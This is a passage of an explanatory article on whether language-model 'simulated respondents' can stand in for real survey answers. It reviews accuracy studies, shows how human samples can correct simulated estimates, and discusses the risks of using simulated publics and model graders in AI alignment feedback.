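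Researchers would have to report results separately for each model version, because a newer or larger model isn't always a better simulator. In Pohl and colleagues' study, the lightweight Gemini 3 Flash predicted individual ratings more accurately than GPT-5.2. Hoq and Weninger found that even when models got the direction of an effect right, its size varied from model to model. Researchers would also need new questions to test later models, which may learn the human results in training once those results are public.

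## Whether simulated answers can inform policy and AI alignment

Governments and campaigns most want simulated answers when nobody has yet asked the public, but at that point there are no real answers to check the simulated ones against. AI developers have the same problem if they use simulated answers to decide how their models should behave. If a model reacts to emotional wording differently than people would, the harm depends on what decision its answers inform and whether any real people are also asked the question.

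### How simulated polls compare with real ones

A policymaker needs a simulation to at least get the overall level of support right. Aaron Smith and colleagues at Pew (2026) tested this in *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* with digital twins, simulated respondents that each copy one real person using detailed facts about them. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, exaggerated differences between demographic groups, and made some answers look nearly universal. If almost every twin already gives the same answer, a loaded word can't push many more towards it.

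A digital twin modeled on a real person doesn't necessarily answer like that person. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the correlation between twins' answers and those of the people they copied was only about 0.2, and it was lower on political topics. Earlier twins, which Joon Sung Park and colleagues built from interviews with about 1,000 people, seemed much more accurate. They reproduced those people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later, according to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026).

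A twin can have high accuracy and a low correlation. Suppose 80% of people answer "yes" to a question, and people repeat their own answer 90% of the time. A twin that always says "yes" matches 80% of the answers, which makes it 89% as accurate as the people, but its answers don't show who says "no".

Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, has published a series of tests of simulated respondents. It has a commercial interest in simulations failing, but it describes its prompts and methods in detail. In *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2025), it gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 personas based on 1,500 American adults. Some prompts also included whether the person had voted in 2024 and what they thought of Donald Trump's tariffs.

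The extra facts didn't reliably help. A different combination of model and prompt came closest to the human answers on each of the three questions. The combination that was best on voting intention for Congress, within 1 point of the human survey, was the worst on Trump's approval rating. A campaign that tuned its simulation to past election results could therefore make it less accurate on other questions.

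When given all the extra facts, GPT-5 misestimated opinion on immigration by 11.3 points. The question asked whether most "undocumented immigrants" should get a path to legal status or be deported. Morris and colleagues used only that wording, so the test can't show whether the word "undocumented" contributed to the error.

Later experiments had a similar pattern. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns's simulated poll came within 2.1 points of a real one on Trump's approval but was up to 12.8 points off on newer or less prominent questions. Raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Errors for subgroups were larger in Verasight's first test, averaging 10 points and reaching 30 for the smallest groups, according to its *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*.

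The company's 2026 election test is the fairest of the series, because the results couldn't have been in the model's training data. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* describes forecasts for 14 races, made five weeks before the vote. The company created 1,000 personas per state and had OpenAI's GPT-6-sol estimate how likely each was to vote for each party. The forecasts of the margin between the two parties had a root-mean-square error of 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. The simulation correctly predicted 9 of the 14 winners, one fewer than the polling averages.

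Fourteen races are too few to show that polls are better in general, especially since errors in different states are often in the same direction. Both methods overestimated Republicans, the simulation by 5.7 points on average and the polls by 3.8. That difference accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between their squared errors. But elections should be an easy case for a simulation, because party predicts votes so well and Verasight had adjusted its personas to match the 2024 result.

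The election personas also understated the differences between demographic groups, whereas Pew's twins exaggerated them. This may be partly due to how researchers read a model's answers, since taking each persona's most likely answer can make groups look more uniform than averaging the probabilities does. The questions and personas also differed, so we can't tell from these two tests which error is more common.

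A study with the opposite commercial interest reached a more favourable conclusion. It was led by Michael Muthukrishna of the London School of Economics (LSE) and Ben Warner of both LSE and Electric Twin, which makes simulated audiences. They ran the same survey through several platforms that recruit human participants and compared the results with Electric Twin's simulated ones. Estimates of how people would vote differed by 10 to 20 points between the human platforms, according to Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study*. Muthukrishna told CMOtech Asia that on most questions the simulated answers fell within the range of the human ones.

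This is a reasonable comparison for a campaign that would otherwise use a cheap online panel, but it is less reassuring about wording effects. A panel with too many Republicans has too many of them in both halves of a split ballot, so much of the error cancels out when a researcher compares the two wordings. A model's error may change with the wording, in which case it doesn't cancel out. A human panel that is 10 points off on voting could therefore measure a wording effect better than a simulation that is 3 points off.

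### When a wording error changes a decision

In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), Allen Porter describes a campaign manager who, the morning after a debate, asks a model what undecided voters think and gets an answer within minutes. Porter argues that the main danger is an answer that sounds reasonable, because nobody will question it.

In the invented example from the start, 62% of people were in favour under the emotional wording and 50% under the neutral one, while the model's figures were 71% and 41%. Suppose a government will introduce a policy only if two-thirds of the public support it, and drop it if fewer than 45% do. A simulation with the emotional wording would lead the government to introduce the policy, and one with the neutral wording would lead it to drop it. The human answers would support neither decision under either wording.

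Simulated answers could mislead even a campaign that only needs to know which of its messages is best. Models seem to exaggerate some effects more than others, which can change how the messages rank. If a model exaggerated every effect by the same factor, the best message would still come first.

Suppose message A makes a strong argument in plain words, and message B makes a weaker argument in frightening words. Among people, A's better argument is worth 6 points and B's frightening words are worth 4, so A wins by 2 points. If the model judges the arguments correctly but multiplies the effect of the emotional words by R, it estimates B's lead as

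$$L_B = 4R - 6$$

With any effect ratio above 1.5, the model ranks the wrong message first. At 2.5, the ratio in the invented example, B appears to win by 4 points, so the campaign would run the more frightening but less persuasive advertisement. Flattening can cause the opposite mistake. If the frightening words were worth 8 points, B would be the better message, but a model with a ratio below 0.75 would rank A first.

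How much such mistakes matter depends on how the simulated answers are used. Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, and his colleagues have proposed rules, which Karpas discussed with him, for political parties that want to use simulated focus groups. They advise against using simulations to find out how voters make sense of politics. When choosing a message or a position, they say, a party should consider how risky the decision is and how closely the simulation resembles real voters. Novelli considers internal brainstorming close to risk-free, but he wouldn't base a decision about joining an alliance on simulated voters.

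Pretesting a questionnaire on a language model carries little risk, provided that people answer the final version. The pretest might reveal that a question is confusing or that a term sounds partisan, and a false alarm wastes only a few minutes. A missed problem is more serious, because the pollster may stop looking for it. In Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, the model almost never chose some options that more than 5% of people selected on questions that allowed several answers. A pollster who dropped those options after a simulated pretest would have removed answers that people actually choose. Similarly, a pollster shouldn't assume that a word is harmless just because it didn't change the model's answers.

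Ranking messages is riskier, but useful if the campaign then tests the leading ones on people. The high correlations in the *Nature* study suggest that a model could cut a list of twenty messages to five better than chance. It would be much less reliable at showing that any of the five works. Hullman and colleagues point out that models produced many false positives in Cui and colleagues' replication of psychology experiments. Depending on the model, up to 83% of the effects that weren't significant among people were significant in the simulation. Some of the human studies may have been too small to detect a real effect, but that is unlikely to explain so many false positives. A campaign that tested twenty versions of a slogan on a model could easily find several versions that seemed to work even if voters didn't care about the differences.

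Estimating public support and identifying which groups hold which views are the riskiest uses, because nothing later in the process corrects the results. Porter cites the 2024 study by Bisbee and colleagues, who compared relationships between variables in simulated and real answers to the American National Election Studies. In the simulated data, 48% of the relationships were significantly different from the real ones, and nearly a third of those went in the opposite direction. A government that used such data to predict reactions to a word like "welfare" could be wrong about which groups the word would upset, as well as how many people it would upset overall.

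Hullman and colleagues similarly distinguish exploratory from confirmatory research. A simulation can help researchers decide what to test, and a mistake at that stage wastes some effort. If the simulation is meant to be the evidence, success on earlier studies doesn't rule out a systematic error on the new one, so researchers need human answers to the same question.

### Correcting simulated answers with human ones

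A small human sample can correct a large simulated one. The pollster simulates answers for many personas, and also asks some real people the question and simulates an answer for each of them. The real people show how far off the model is on average, and the pollster adds that error back. For each wording,

$$\bar{y}_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - f_i)$$

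where f is a simulated answer, y is a real one, N is the number of personas and n is the number of real people. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. It resembles a much older method in survey research, as Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, point out. The model can be badly biased without biasing the result, because the second term removes the bias, on average.

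In the invented example, suppose the pollster puts each wording to 200 people, and the average errors come out at −9 and +9 points.

| Wording | Simulated | Human minus simulated | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 71% | −9 | 62% |
| Neutral | 41% | +9 | 50% |
| Wording effect | 30 points | −18 | 12 points |

The correction works only because real people answered both versions. If the pollster had measured the error on the neutral wording alone and added 9 points to both figures, the results would have been 80% and 50%, and the wording effect would still be 30 points. Bang and colleagues' calibration had a similar weakness because they fitted it only to personas who had read no news frame.

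Since the pollster needs a human split ballot anyway, the simulation has to earn its place by making the estimate more precise. With 200 people per version and no model, the 95% interval for the wording effect is about 10 points either way:

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{200} + \frac{0.50 \times 0.50}{200}} \approx \pm 0.097$$

The corrected estimate has a narrower interval if the model predicts some of the variation between people, because the human sample is then needed only to estimate the model's errors. If the predictions remove a fifth of the variance and there are enough personas to make their sampling error negligible, the interval shrinks by a factor of √0.8, to about 9 points. Interviewing 25% more people would narrow it by the same amount.

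Published gains are smaller. Wei and Zhu tested the method on 37 questions from the General Social Survey and 46 from a national health survey, using census data on more than 3 million people in place of invented personas. They compared language models with ordinary statistical models trained on earlier rounds of the surveys. The table applies their average gains to the 400 people in the example.

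| Source of predictions | Gain in effective sample size | Equivalent extra interviews | Interval for the wording effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | ±9.7 points |
| Best language model, General Social Survey | 2.8% | 11 | ±9.5 |
| Statistical model, General Social Survey | 7.5% | 30 | ±9.3 |
| Statistical model, health survey | 12.2% | 49 | ±9.1 |
| Invented example | 25% | 100 | ±8.6 |

On opinion questions, the language model would have been worth about 11 extra interviews. At $20 an interview that is $220, which may exceed the cost of running the model but is a small saving for a pollster. Wei and Zhu measured gains for averages and for relationships between variables, not for wording effects, so the table relies on the assumption that the gains carry over to each version of a question.

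The size of the gain depends on how closely predictions track individual answers. A properly scaled prediction removes a share of the variance equal to the square of its correlation with those answers, so removing a fifth requires a correlation of about 0.45. GPT-5-mini reached 0.44 when it predicted people's ratings of their own health. With a correlation of 0.2, like that of the digital twins, the predictions would remove only 4% of the variance. A model can therefore be good at predicting average effects, as GPT-4 was in the *Nature* study, and still do little to make a survey's estimates more precise.

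Poorly scaled predictions can make the estimate worse. If the pollster used a single simulated "yes" or "no" for each person, and those answers were unrelated to the real ones, the interval in the example would widen to about 13 points. Averaging the model's probabilities avoids much of that noise. The pollster can also give the predictions less weight, down to zero if they don't help. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* derives such weighting methods for randomised experiments, some of which set a separate weight for each condition. These methods give unbiased estimates of a treatment effect, so they should also work for a split ballot, where the treatment is the wording.

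One advantage of language models here is that they don't need earlier answers to the same question. In Wei and Zhu's test on self-rated health, an ordinary statistical model needed about 1,000 real answers to match GPT-5-mini, and a new question has none. When only the wording is new, answers to the old wording are often usable, because the correction allows biased predictions. A pollster could predict answers about a newly named benefit from past answers about "assistance to the poor", then use the human sample to correct for the new name.

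The method can't fix a poor human sample. If the people who agree to take part differ from those who refuse, the correction will shift the simulated answers towards those of the participants rather than those of the whole population. The correction is also unreliable for small groups. A pollster with 400 respondents may have only 20 Black Republicans, or ten for each of two wordings, which is too few to measure the model's error for that group reliably.

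### Simulated publics and the rules for AI

AI developers also need to know what people want. They use alignment feedback, meaning judgements about how an AI system should behave, to write rules for their models and to train them. Some of those judgements are much like poll answers. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting list.

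Real people cast those votes, but personas could cast them instead. *Generative Social Choice*, by Sara Fish and colleagues (2023), simulates some of people's judgments. In one application, people gave their views on how far chatbots should adapt to individual users. A language model then predicted how much each person would agree with statements they hadn't rated, and the method used those predictions to choose a few statements that represented the group. Unlike a fully simulated public, this method still started from people's own words.

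There are good reasons to simulate more of the process. Developers revise their rules often, and running a new survey each time would be slow. AI systems also have users in many countries, including groups that are hard to recruit for surveys. A developer could ask simulated respondents about thousands of situations, which is more than any person would sit through. Hullman and colleagues report that researchers have made similar arguments for simulating long questionnaires and hard-to-reach groups.

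But developers also have the fewest human answers to check simulations against in these cases. Simulations may also be poorly suited to questions about AI. Many people have thought little about what a chatbot should do, so their answers may depend on the wording, and a model has few past polls to learn from.

A rule for AI systems could be worded as "An AI system should alert the police if a user seems dangerous" or as "An AI system should inform on users who seem dangerous." People would probably prefer the first version, though nobody knows by how much. A model that exaggerated the difference could make the rule look popular in one version and unacceptable in the other. The experiments by Anthropic and by Fish and colleagues didn't compare loaded and neutral versions of a rule, so this risk is an inference from the survey evidence.

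In Anthropic's experiment, people voted on statements about what an AI should do, and the researchers then rewrote the popular ones as instructions for choosing between replies. A loaded word in a statement could change how people vote, and a word added in the rewriting could change how the model applies the instruction, so tests of wording would need to cover both stages.

Another objection is that simulated answers may reflect the model's own leanings rather than the public's. The models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested leaned towards Democrats' answers by default. A persona prompt should reduce that lean, but Chapala and colleagues' personas still gave socially approved answers too often. If a developer used its own model to simulate the public, some of the apparent agreement with the developer's rules would come from the model's training on those rules.

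Repeating the process could make the error larger. Let h be the share of people who favour a rule and m the share that the model leans towards when it has no information about the public. Suppose the simulated public gives a mixture of the two, plus an error e caused by the wording, and the developer then trains the next model to match the result:

$$m_{\text{next}} = k\,h + (1-k)\,m + e$$

Here k is the weight of real information about the public. With no wording error, the model's lean shrinks each time and m approaches h. But a wording error that recurs in every round accumulates until

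$$m = h + \frac{e}{k}$$

Suppose a model starts out matching the public, the loaded wording adds 9 points of error in each round of training, and half of the existing error carries over to the next round. The gap between the model and the public then grows toward 18 points. This toy calculation assumes that training a model on a rule changes what it predicts about other people. If that is even partly true, a developer would need fresh human answers at each round to keep the error from building up.

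Simulated answers might also shift the public's views. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, told Karpas she worries about politicians using AI to learn what the public thinks and then repeating it to the public. People may come to believe that others hold those views and adjust their own. An AI company could have the same influence if it used personas to determine "the public's" rules for chatbots and then announced them.

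### Models that grade other models' answers

Developers already use models in place of people for a different kind of alignment feedback. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model choose the better of two replies to the same request according to a written principle, such as which was less harmful. They then trained another model on those choices. The model's choices replaced human judgements about harm, but people still judged helpfulness.

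Unlike a simulated respondent, a grader of this kind usually has no persona, and it applies a principle rather than answering as a described person would. That changes what counts as a correct reaction to emotional wording. If the grader's job is to predict which reply people would prefer when they read a given question, its wording effect should match theirs, and the ideal effect ratio is 1. If its job is to apply a rule, an emotional word that doesn't change the rule's meaning shouldn't change the verdict at all, so matching the human reaction would be a mistake.

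Model graders cost much less than human graders, and their average agreement with people can be high. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences between chatbots' replies more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But when they swapped the order of the two replies, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only about 65% of cases. Current models may do better, since some have become less sensitive to the order of answer options. The result still shows that a model can agree well with people overall and yet react strongly to something irrelevant.

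Some evidence suggests that the wording of a principle matters. Bai and colleagues noticed that their grader often favoured replies that were accusatory or overreacted to the user. They rewrote some principles to discourage this, and the trained model seemed to improve. But the new principles had a different meaning, so the change doesn't isolate the effect of tone. Neither Bai and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues compared an emotional principle with a neutral one that had the same meaning.

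The effect of emotional wording on a grader therefore has to be inferred from other experiments, and it probably depends on the grading format. If a grader is asked whether a reply is "horrifying" instead of "harmful", fewer replies should qualify, so the pass rate would rise even if the grader had no reaction to emotion. When the grader compares two replies, the stronger word applies to both, and their ranking may stay the same.

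Political terms could be a problem in both formats. The models in Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' study often changed sides when a question used the other side's terms, and Törnberg and Schimmel's models adjusted their answers to the asker's politics. A principle about "protecting undocumented migrants" could lead a grader to favour different replies from one about "respectful treatment of illegal immigrants", partly because the grader can infer from the wording what the principle's author wants to hear. Developers who shared the author's politics would find this especially hard to notice.

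Results also depend on which model grades the replies. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' study, open-weight models seemed to change sides in their written replies more than twice as often under one grader as under another. The replies were identical, so the difference came entirely from the graders. A developer who compared two wordings with one grader might be measuring how that grader scores replies as much as the effect of the wording.

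Human checks can help here as they do in surveys. If people judge a random sample of the same pairs, the correction formula can show, for example, that a grader chooses cautious replies 9 percentage points too often under one version of a principle. But training uses the individual verdicts, and the formula corrects only the average without identifying which verdicts are wrong. A developer would have to rewrite the principle, retrain the grader or collect more human judgements on the affected topics.

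Using several versions of a principle is an easier precaution. Bai and colleagues picked one of 16 principles at random for each comparison and found that this made the results more robust. The same approach could average out a grader's reaction to one odd word, but it wouldn't remove a bias that all the versions share, such as a preference for the developers' own terms.
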